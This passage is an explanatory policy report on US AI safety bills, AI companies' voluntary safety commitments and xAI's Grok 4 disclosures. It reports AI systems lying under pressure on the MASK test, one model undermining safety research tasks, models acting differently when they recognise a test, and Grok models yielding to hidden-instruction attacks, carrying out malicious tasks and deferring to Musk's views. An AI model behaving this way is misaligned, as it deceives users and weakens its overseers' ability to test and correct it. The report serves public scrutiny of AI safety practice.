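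The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, also relies on independent verification organisations, but it would bar developers from releasing an advanced model until the government approved it. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Hashim and colleagues note that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

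Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text for the SAFE AI Act on December 2. Maloy is a Republican, so the bill is the only bipartisan proposal of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

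The SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Rep. Sara Jacobs said the aim was for Americans' safety never to depend on "a company's promise" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

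Anthropic's draft bill is much narrower. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

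| Proposal | Who tests | What allows the government to block a model | What it could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Registered independent evaluators, whom developers may pay | An imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, from one of three causes | Release or use |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | A judgement that the model is dangerous | Development or deployment, in the July version |
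| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Nothing further, since release has to wait for approval | Release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Failure to meet federal standards, or an unacceptable danger | Release, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits |

The proposals would treat Heron very differently. Under Anthropic's draft, the government probably could not block it, because helping with one dangerous laboratory task falls short of an imminent attack with 50 victims. The FRONTIER Act would let Larkfield launch on Tuesday unless an official intervened, while the MONITOR Act would make it wait for an official's approval. An overworked regulator would therefore tend to let models through under the FRONTIER Act and hold them up under the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act would involve the government earliest, before Larkfield's own engineers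 could use Heron in their work.

None of this will happen soon. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months, so they would not have applied until June 2028 even if Congress had passed the bill on the day the draft appeared. If the current Congress does not pass the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills before it ends in January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

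### The case against a government gate

The most common objection is political. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, says a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". A president could block a critic's model and approve a donor's, and the public would struggle to prove that safety was not the reason.

Both sides can use the events of June 2026 as evidence. Opponents of approval can point out that the government had barely begun to supervise frontier models when people started asking whether it was using its power to retaliate. Supporters can answer that this happened without a licensing law, and that a statute with a written standard and a right of appeal would have made an arbitrary decision easier to challenge. But formal independence may not be enough. The Commerce Department's testing centre is supposed to be independent, but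 a White House office recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Regulators can also become too friendly with the industry they supervise, a problem known as regulatory capture. A frontier AI regulator would deal with the same few companies every month, depend on them for technical knowledge and probably lose staff to them. Strict approval rules could also protect these established companies more than the public, because they could afford a permanent team to handle applications, while a new competitor might run out of money waiting for an answer.

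Another difficulty is expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an approval requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity, so the agency would need enough staff and equipment to keep up with every frontier release. But the institute also notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, few enough that the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. SecureBio produced its first findings on GPT-6.2 Astra in only four days, but those came from a narrow set of biology tests, and an approval decision would have to cover every serious risk.

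Delaying releases also has drawbacks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, so a 30-day review of each model would take up 40% of that interval, unless the company could continue its own preparations during the review. Stratfor argued that the June restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Delay also keeps a model from people who would use it to find and repair software flaws, while attackers can keep working with the open models they already have. But a delay of a few weeks does little harm compared with the $2 trillion epidemic in the Larkfield example. Whether reviews are worth the delay depends on how often the regulator would stop something dangerous, and nobody has good figures for that.

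Some opponents of approval would rather build on existing cooperation. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's centre test models before release, and other developers agreed in 2026 to do the same. The James Madison Institute cites a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that would need no new law. Companies would share models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release so that the government could identify threats and coordinate a response.

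Disclosure only to the NSA would also leave the public uninformed. Browser makers and DNA manufacturers cannot prepare for a danger they have not been told about, and researchers cannot check whether the government asked the right questions. Release approval has the same weakness unless the law also requires officials to publish their reasons. Because the three congressional proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, a developer with federal approval would still have to publish the transparency report that California requires.

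## Whether companies have kept their voluntary promises

AI companies have mostly kept the promises that were easy to keep. The leading developers publish safety frameworks and now publish long reports on their main models. They have been worse at keeping promises that could delay a launch, and four of them have weakened earlier pledges to stop development if a model became too dangerous.

### Sixteen companies, eight commitments

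Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. For red-teaming, the indicators were whether a company did it internally, whether it brought in outsiders, and whether the attacks covered every risk on the White House's list.

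For each indicator, the researchers looked for proof in what the company had published by December 31, 2024, such as blog posts, system cards and rules for reporting bugs. They ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. The average was 53%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on frontier AI safety.

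| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |

The highest figure overstates the companies' performance, because those that make no audio or image models got full marks automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. The paper gives both 17% and 23% for weight security, because Palantir scores zero in the text but gets full marks in the charts.

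The scores for public reporting are the most relevant to disclosure laws. All 16 companies had published information about their models' capabilities, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting safety evaluations. Some of the other eleven develop few models of their own, so they had less to report. Still, Wang and colleagues note that the market clearly rewards companies for describing capabilities, and the results suggest it rewards safety reports much less.

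A score of zero does not prove that a company broke a commitment. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may protect its model weights well but have good security reasons not to disclose how. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, since OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without them. All 30 indicators count equally, so a company could offset low scores on testing by supporting education programmes.

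Nobody monitored the commitments or had the job of deciding what they meant, so companies could declare their own success. Meta, for example, said that publishing material on its models met its promise to share information about risks. Wang and colleagues gave it no credit for that, because they read the promise as covering information that the public does not see.

### How many Seoul signers published a framework

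The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each signer promised to publish a safety framework by the summit in February 2025. A list that METR posted on February 8, just before the summit, includes frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. So at least half of the sixteen original signers met the deadline.

Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework, including ten of the original sixteen. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Mistral and Zhipu still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

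The twelve include all the leading American developers, so the promise worked best among the companies whose compliance mattered most. But a company can keep the promise with a weak framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in late 2025. Anthropic's, one of the most detailed, earned only about a third of the marks.

### Missing and late system cards

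Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and said it beat competitors by "meaningful margins" on industry benchmarks. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had published no safety report for the model. Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager". Google published a longer report in late June.

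That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They complained about the delay, the lack of detail on outside tests, and Google's refusal to say whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute had tested Gemini 2.5. But Google had told Time magazine that it shared the model with the institute only after releasing it.

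Google had some basis for its defence. The Seoul text set no deadline for reports on individual models, and Google called the March version a preview. In the model's card, Google promised a detailed report once the model family was "generally available". But the public could already use the preview, so any dangers were present. SB 53 would not allow this delay for a new frontier model, even one the company calls a preview.

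OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (report reproduced by AllSides, 2025). The 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful overall than those already released, and OpenAI's reasoning models did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, so OpenAI probably didn't break its promise. But OpenAI itself decided that the promise did not apply, and nobody could overrule that decision.

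OpenAI has since become more thorough. By autumn 2026, its *Deployment safety* page listed additions to system cards for fairly small changes, such as an October update to GPT-6 Luna.

Meta was late with its safety report on Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI programme. At the launch on April 8, 2026, Meta said it had evaluated the model extensively, according to Fortune (2026). Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the report as part of that day's announcements, but Built In's *Muse Spark Is Meta's Biggest AI Bet Yet* described it as still "upcoming". The version Meta (2026) published is dated April 28. SB 53 was already in force, but a much shorter document on launch day could have satisfied it.

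| Model | Released | Safety report dated | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 6 pages |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None | — |
| Meta Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | April 28, 2026 | — |
| Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 319 pages |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | Web page |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon | — | October 13, 2026, or earlier | — |
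| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 17, 2026 | November 17, 2026 | Web page |

Google's own records make it hard to judge whether it publishes model cards on time. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives a single date for each card, which may be when Google published the card or when it last changed it. The date listed for Gemini 2.5 Pro is June 27, 2025, ten weeks after that model's first card came out.

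Deep in its long *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed that it had limited how well Claude would help people build frontier language models. Willison (2026) credits another reader, Jonathon Ready, with drawing attention to the passage, because users would not know when the limit was affecting their answers. Anthropic amended its description of the safeguard two days after the card's date, so disclosure worked in this case, but only because someone had read that far.

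A long report can also make bad news easy to miss. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, points to a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Anthropic reported this result under a reassuring headline. Simula also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, and saw similar problems in system cards from OpenAI and Google. A ten-page report that listed each test, its result and the threshold for concern might be more useful than a 300-page report in which readers had to search for them.

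### What the independent ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their overall safety practices, including some they never promised to adopt. Seven outside experts rated nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Only five of the nine had published a safety framework. Of the four that had not, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed the Seoul commitments, so they broke no promise by not publishing one.

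The grades reflect the judges' views as well as the companies' conduct. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the judges share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let anyone download their models. It said that customers can add their own safeguards to such models and that outsiders can inspect them. That is a fair point about how to judge safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

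*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University, suggests that companies have become more secretive. It scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, models and users, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to report on their own practices, down from 74% the year before.

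The fall in the average overstates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without those four companies, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they may account for roughly half of the drop. The drop in participation is better evidence of a retreat, because harder indicators would not directly cause it. Even Anthropic, which did well in the *AI Safety Index*, left the Stanford researchers to compile its initial report.

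A company's rating depends heavily on what is being measured. IBM scored 95 on Stanford's index, the highest in the index's history, but had not published the framework for severe risks that it promised in Seoul.

### Pledges to pause

Keeping a promise to stop developing or releasing a dangerous model could cost a company far more than publishing a report late. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger levels.

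Anthropic made the clearest change. It had committed to pause regardless of what its competitors did. Under version 3.0 of its framework, released in February 2026, it will instead consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors are doing. OpenAI's framework likewise allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments. One thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

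Companies need to revise their frameworks as testing methods and models improve. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, and the *AI Safety Index* describes the latest frameworks from several companies as fuller than earlier ones. But a company can add detail about its tests while weakening its commitment to act on the results.

The companies have a reasonable argument for pausing only if their competitors do too. If Larkfield stops work on Heron and Dunmore carries on, Larkfield loses its place in the market and the public may still face a dangerous model from a less careful company. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support a pause if their competitors joined on terms everyone could verify. The same argument also supports a law that binds every company.

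The new wording also fits poorly with the Seoul commitments, which all four companies signed and which made no exception for what rivals did. None of the four has openly broken its promise to hold back a model that exceeds its own risk threshold, because each company still decides whether its models exceed that threshold.

Two months after Anthropic rewrote its framework, it announced Mythos, whose skill at cyberattacks alarmed governments. The timing looks awkward, but it is unclear from the dates alone whether early test results influenced the rewrite. However, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos at first and released a version to the general public only in June, with additional safeguards, although no law required it to wait.

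### Would the promises survive a costly test?

Defenders of voluntary commitments can point to how quickly companies began publishing safety frameworks. None had done so before September 2023, and twelve had by the end of 2025. System cards have become routine enough that Google publishes them for robots and music generators. Companies have also disclosed information that could hurt them, as when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's top danger level for cyberattacks.

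Critics can answer that the norm weakened when following it required real sacrifices. Google and Meta published late reports on models they were using to catch up with or overtake rivals. Companies also weakened their pledges to pause as models approached the abilities that had prompted those pledges. On the evidence so far, the defenders are more convincing about whether companies publish reports, and the critics are more convincing about whether companies hold back. Anthropic's handling of Mythos is the best counterexample to the critics' view, but delaying a release for a few months is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a model.

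Launches in 2026 are weaker evidence of voluntary compliance than they seem, because SB 53 had already taken effect. OpenAI may have published its system cards on launch day out of habit, or because California now required something similar. What companies publish beyond the legal requirements is a better test. SB 53 excuses smaller frontier developers from reporting safety tests, so if most of them publish the results anyway, the norm of disclosure probably has some influence apart from the law. That influence is probably weaker if the large developers start cutting their cards down to the summaries that SB 53 requires.

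Testing a company's restraint would require a harder case, in which the company finds that its model has crossed a threshold it set while a competitor is ahead. Outsiders would then need to know when the company first saw the result and which version of its framework applied that day. They could find the version in the framework's published history, but the date would have to come from the company, an auditor with access to its records, or an employee willing to speak up.

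## The Grok 4 release and what a disclosure law would have changed

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and published the results of its safety tests 42 days later. If California's SB 53 had been in force, xAI would very probably have had to publish a summary of its tests on launch day. The law would not have required better tests or a later launch, and it would have done nothing about the antisemitic posts that had embarrassed the company that week.

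### Six weeks without a system card

xAI had promised in the Seoul commitments of May 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, but without a deadline. It had not signed the 2023 White House commitments, and the safety framework it published in February 2025 was only a draft.

In early July 2025 the version of Grok that replies to users on X, Musk's social network, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI later apologised for the "horrific behavior". X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, resigned on July 9, and xAI launched Grok 4 a few hours later, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

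xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Nolan (2025) asked the company whether a card existed or would follow, and got no reply (*Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

Safety researchers at two rival companies publicly criticized xAI. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He said it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* that Marks acknowledged Google and OpenAI also had problems with safety reports, but said they at least tested their models before release and wrote down what they found.

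Both men's employers stood to gain if customers distrusted Grok, and OpenAI had launched GPT-4.1 without a card only three months earlier. Still, anyone could confirm their main complaint, that xAI had published nothing, though their suspicion that it had tested nothing was a guess. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that this was "false" and that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. For six weeks, outsiders had no test results with which to check either claim.

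Al-Sibai reports that an anonymous researcher tested Grok 4 and concluded that it had "no meaningful safety guardrails". Other users noticed that it searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI confirmed this and explained that when users asked the model what it thought, it had looked for the company's or Musk's views to align itself with them. The company then changed the model's instructions and published the changes, which was a useful voluntary disclosure but came after users had already found the problem.

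### What xAI published on August 20

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) covers two versions of the model, one for xAI's own website and apps and one that businesses can build into their software (the API).

| Test | What it measures | Grok 4's result | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving practical problems in virus experiments | 60% (API), 71% (web) | 22.1% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure | 47% (API), 44% (web) | 38.4% |
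| CyBench | Solving 40 hacking puzzles without hints | 43% | Not given |
| xAI's refusal test | Answering plainly harmful requests | 0%, or up to 1% under jailbreaks | Does not apply |
| AgentHarm | Carrying out malicious tasks that take several steps | 14% | Does not apply |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 43% | Does not apply |

xAI ran the biology and hacking tests with the safeguards off, to find out what the model could do. It named biology as the area of highest concern, and said it had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. It also cited outside testing, by a body it did not name, which found Grok 4 weaker than a human professional at complete cyberattacks. It did not test for radiological or nuclear risks, because it thought that governments kept the dangerous information and materials under close control.

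So Hendrycks was right that xAI had tests to report. But the card gives no dates for them, so it is unclear whether xAI ran them before launch. The card also describes the safeguards in place "as of this writing", in August, so the near-zero rates on the refusal test are compatible with the anonymous researcher's finding that the July version had hardly any safeguards.

The refusal test also covers a fairly easy case, because xAI built it from requests that showed clear criminal intent and instructed Grok 4 to refuse such requests. A person who wants dangerous information can ask for it without revealing any criminal intent. At least one outside tester reported that Grok 4 still answered some plainly dangerous questions in the days after xAI published the model card.

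### A pass mark of one lie in two

On the same day, xAI (2025) replaced its draft framework with a final one, the Risk Management Framework, which set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on MASK had to be below 1 in 2.

The MASK benchmark has about 1,000 questions, which testers ask a model both with and without a reason to lie. In one, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester also asks the model the same question outside that role. If the model answers no to the tester but yes to the tourist, its answer to the tourist counts as a lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which the model lies. Evasive answers do not count as lies, so a model with a rate of 49% may have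 answered truthfully on fewer than 51% of the questions.

Critics thought a limit of one lie in two was absurdly lax and that MASK was the wrong test. xAI's framework uses MASK to guard against loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. But a model that invents facts to please whoever gave it a marketing job is behaving very differently from one that deceives its developers for purposes of its own. A model with hidden aims might also notice the test and behave well, and xAI acknowledged in the framework that models may act differently when they recognise a test.

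Outsiders could check whether xAI followed this rule, unlike a promise of "appropriate" testing. About a week after publishing the framework, xAI released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. AI Lab Watch, a group that monitors AI companies' safety practices, pointed out the breach, and Drew reported it in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* just after Newsom signed SB 53. xAI argued in the model card that the result mattered little because people would use the model mainly for programming, but the framework made no exception for programming models.

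xAI exceeded its limit again in September. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives a rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it answers at once. xAI found that a short instruction to be truthful cut these figures to 21% and 54%, but it released the model without the instruction and recommended that software developers add it themselves. This also contradicted the August framework, in which xAI had said that it directly instructs its models not to deceive users.

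Before 2026, xAI could do this without legal penalty. Under SB 53, the same conduct could bring a fine, even though the state did not choose the limit.

### Whether SB 53 would have covered Grok 4

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. xAI's model card for Grok 4 omits the number of operations used in training, so outsiders have to estimate it.

Colossus, the Memphis supercomputer on which xAI trained Grok 4, had 100,000 graphics chips in September 2024 and more than 200,000 by May 2025, SiliconANGLE reports. xAI later said that Grok 4's training began around September 2024. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for Nvidia's chips of that generation, the first 100,000 would have done about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day and reached the threshold in 29 days. About ten months passed between the start of training and the launch,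 so Grok 4 would have passed the threshold even if xAI had spent nine-tenths of those chips' time on other work.

An estimate from the model's size is less conclusive. The newsletter article *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that Grok 4 has 1.7 trillion parameters. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a model of that size would cross the threshold after about 10 trillion tokens. But Grok 4 is a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token. If it used a quarter of them, it would need 39 trillion tokens. xAI says only that its training data ranges from trillions to tens of trillions of tokens. However, this method leaves out the later training that teaches a model to reason, which SB 53 counts. Together, the two estimates suggest that Grok 4 was probably over the threshold.

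The revenue test uses the calendar year before the release, which for Grok 4 was 2024. xAI was a young company and probably earned far less than $500 million that year. But in March 2025 it bought X for $33 billion in stock. X, then called Twitter, had revenue of about $5 billion in 2021, its last full year as a public company, so it would have exceeded $500 million in 2024 even after losing most of its advertisers.

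xAI could have argued that X's revenue in 2024 should not count, since X joined the group only in 2025. The argument would probably have failed, because SB 53 treats companies under common control as affiliates and Musk already controlled both in 2024. The same rule might also have brought in his rocket company, SpaceX.

### What xAI would have owed on launch day

| Grok 4's training | Revenue of xAI and its affiliates in 2024 | Due by July 9, 2025 | Maximum fine for publishing nothing |
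|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million | Transparency report with summaries of risk assessments, their results, outside evaluators' part and other steps under the framework | $1 million |
| More than 10²⁶ operations | $500 million or less | Basic report with contact details, languages, intended uses and restrictions | None |
| 10²⁶ operations or fewer | Any amount | Nothing for this model | None |

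The scenario in the first row is the most likely. In the second, xAI's website and terms of service might already have contained most of what the law required, and the public would have learned nothing about the safety tests.

Under the first row, xAI would also have needed a final framework, but in July it had only the draft. The attorney general could have treated that as a second violation and sought up to $2 million in total. xAI was selling the most powerful version of Grok 4 for $300 a month, so a year of payments from about 560 subscribers would have covered that. New York's RAISE Act would have required much the same documents, with a higher maximum penalty for the second violation.

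How much trouble the report would have caused xAI depends on whether Hendrycks was right about the timing. If xAI had finished its tests by July 9, it only needed to write up the results, and the August card is just seven pages long. If it had tested little or nothing, it could have postponed the launch to run some tests, or launched on time and reported how little testing it had done. The second option would have been legal unless xAI's own framework required more. Many companies would rather test than publish such an admission, but xAI may not be one of them, since it launched Grok 4 in the middle of a scandal.

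A legal duty would also have made the company's safety claims more credible. Hendrycks was an adviser posting on social media, and he risked only his reputation. A transparency report is the company's own statement, and SB 53 penalizes large developers for materially false claims about catastrophic risk.

### What Europe would have required

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, 24 days after the launch. xAI noted in the August card that Grok 4 was available to customers in the EU, but did not say when it was released there. If it was released there before August 2, the grace period for older models gives xAI until August 2027 to comply. If it was released on or after that date, the duties applied from the start, although the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

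If the EU's rules had been fully in force on July 9, Grok 4 would almost certainly have counted as a model with systemic risk, because the first 100,000 chips in Colossus could have reached the EU's lower threshold in about three days. xAI would have had to evaluate the model properly and reduce the risks it found. If the anonymous researcher was right about the safeguards, xAI would have struggled to show that it had done enough to reduce the risks of a model that scored about three times as high as expert virologists.

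The Commission could have restricted the model or fined xAI, but only after the launch. xAI would have had to give the European public only a summary of its training data, so Europeans could still have waited as long as they did for the safety results.

### What the law would have left alone

The tests in the August card would have satisfied California's SB 53 without changes, although most of the biology tests were sets of written questions and xAI reported no trials with people in a laboratory. The law would not have stopped the launch either. The card gives a result for only one release limit, the one on MASK, and Grok 4 met it by a margin of seven points.

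A launch-day report might still have improved the safeguards indirectly. xAI would have had to disclose, while seeking favourable headlines, that Grok 4 far outscored virologists on practical questions about viruses. Reporters would have asked what prevented customers from misusing that knowledge, and expecting that question would have given xAI a reason to install its filters before the launch. It is hard to say whether xAI would have done so, since it was willing to launch without a report and endure the criticism for six weeks.

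SB 53 would not have applied to the antisemitic posts, which came from an earlier version of Grok and fell far outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. It also would not have addressed Barak's complaint that Grok's companion characters encouraged emotional dependence.

European law might have covered more, because its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A chatbot that spreads hatred of Jews across a large social network could arguably qualify. But the AI Office would have had to show that the harm was a foreseeable result of the model's abilities and not just of a badly worded instruction.

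Disclosure does little to fix a problem that everyone can already see. Users posted screenshots of the antisemitic replies, and xAI apologised although no law required it to. Public pressure took much longer to produce the biology results, which outsiders could not see.

xAI's test results for political slant also show the limits of disclosure. The company scores its models from 0 to 1 on whether they describe one side of a political question more favourably than the other. Grok 4 scored 0.36. A month after publishing that score, xAI reported 0.79 for Grok 4 Fast, or 0.89 when the model answered without reasoning, and still released it. Publishing the Grok 4 Fast scores let critics object, but no law required xAI to lower them.

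### xAI's reports before and after SB 53

xAI has released several models since SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its later cards are fuller than the one for Grok 4, but not always punctual.

| Model | First public access | Card dated | SB 53 in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 19, 2025 | September 19, 2025 | No |
| Grok 4.1 | By November 17, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | No |
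| Grok 4.20 | By April 7, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | July 14, 2026 | Yes |

The card for Grok 4 Fast came out with the model, ten days before Newsom signed the law. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) followed in November and describes pre-release safety testing similar to Grok 4's. It is less clear whether xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) was published on time, because it describes the model as already public but does not give its release date.

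xAI, which by then also traded as SpaceXAI, launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but dated the model card six days later. The Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the company may have broken SB 53. At launch, the model was available to every user of Cursor, a popular programming tool, and to businesses through the API. It had not yet reached xAI's consumer apps, but that would not help the company, because SB 53 counts access by any third party as a release. xAI's best defence would be that some shorter document, published by July 8, contained the required summaries.

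The contents of xAI's disclosures improved most in April. xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to test its refusals and look for deception. It added an automated audit, in which another AI system puts the model into invented situations and records how it behaves. It also published human scores beside most of the biology results and included some unflattering findings. For example, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse more often than Grok 4 when a customer's instructions encouraged it.

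Two of the worst results, however, are easy to overlook because their table, unlike most in the card, has no column for Grok 4. A reader has to open the old card to compare the two models. Grok 4.20 carried out 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, compared with 14% for Grok 4. In a test where attackers hid instructions in the material the model was working with, they succeeded 33% of the time, up from 2% for Grok 4. Part of the gap may come from different test conditions, because xAI tested Grok 4 with extra warnings in its instructions.

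The next card, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), was weaker as a safety document. It states that its main purpose is to detail the model's capabilities and show where it is most useful. The first version names no outside safety evaluators and does not refer to the company's framework, though SB 53 requires a large developer's report to cover both.

That version also contained mistakes that changed what the results meant. SpaceXAI wrote that it had run two tests of dangerous biology and chemistry knowledge with safeguards on. In the revised card of July 20, it reported the same scores, 90.9% and 87.3%, but said it had run the section's tests with safeguards off. This meant the scores showed only what the model knew, whereas the first version had suggested that the safeguards let dangerous knowledge through. In a test of exploiting software flaws, the first version compared Grok 4.5's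 80.4% with 0% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which had refused the test. The revised card instead used Anthropic's own figure for Opus without safeguards, 78.1%, which removed most of Grok's lead.

SpaceXAI handled its next corrections more openly. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated August 12, begins with a list of changes made five days later, including corrected results for hacking, self-harm and MASK. The next model, Grok 4.7, also has a card, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*.

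None of this proves that SB 53 changed xAI's behaviour. The company's biggest step, from no card to a card on launch day, came before the law was signed. xAI was less punctual afterwards, but the law is unlikely to have caused that, so the dates alone are not enough to establish its effect. xAI may also have prepared for the law while it was still a bill, so the cards from 2025 do not show what the company would have done without the law.

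xAI faced other pressures over the same period. Critics had attacked it in July 2025, European duties began in August, and it was trying to win business customers, who ask more questions about safety than people chatting on X. Better tools also became available. xAI built the audit in the Grok 4.20 card on Petri 2.0, a program that Anthropic researchers released in 2026, so it could not have run the same audit on Grok 4 at launch. The comparison also covers only a handful of models from one company, and there is no similar company not covered by the law to compare it with.

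### A framework written for the law

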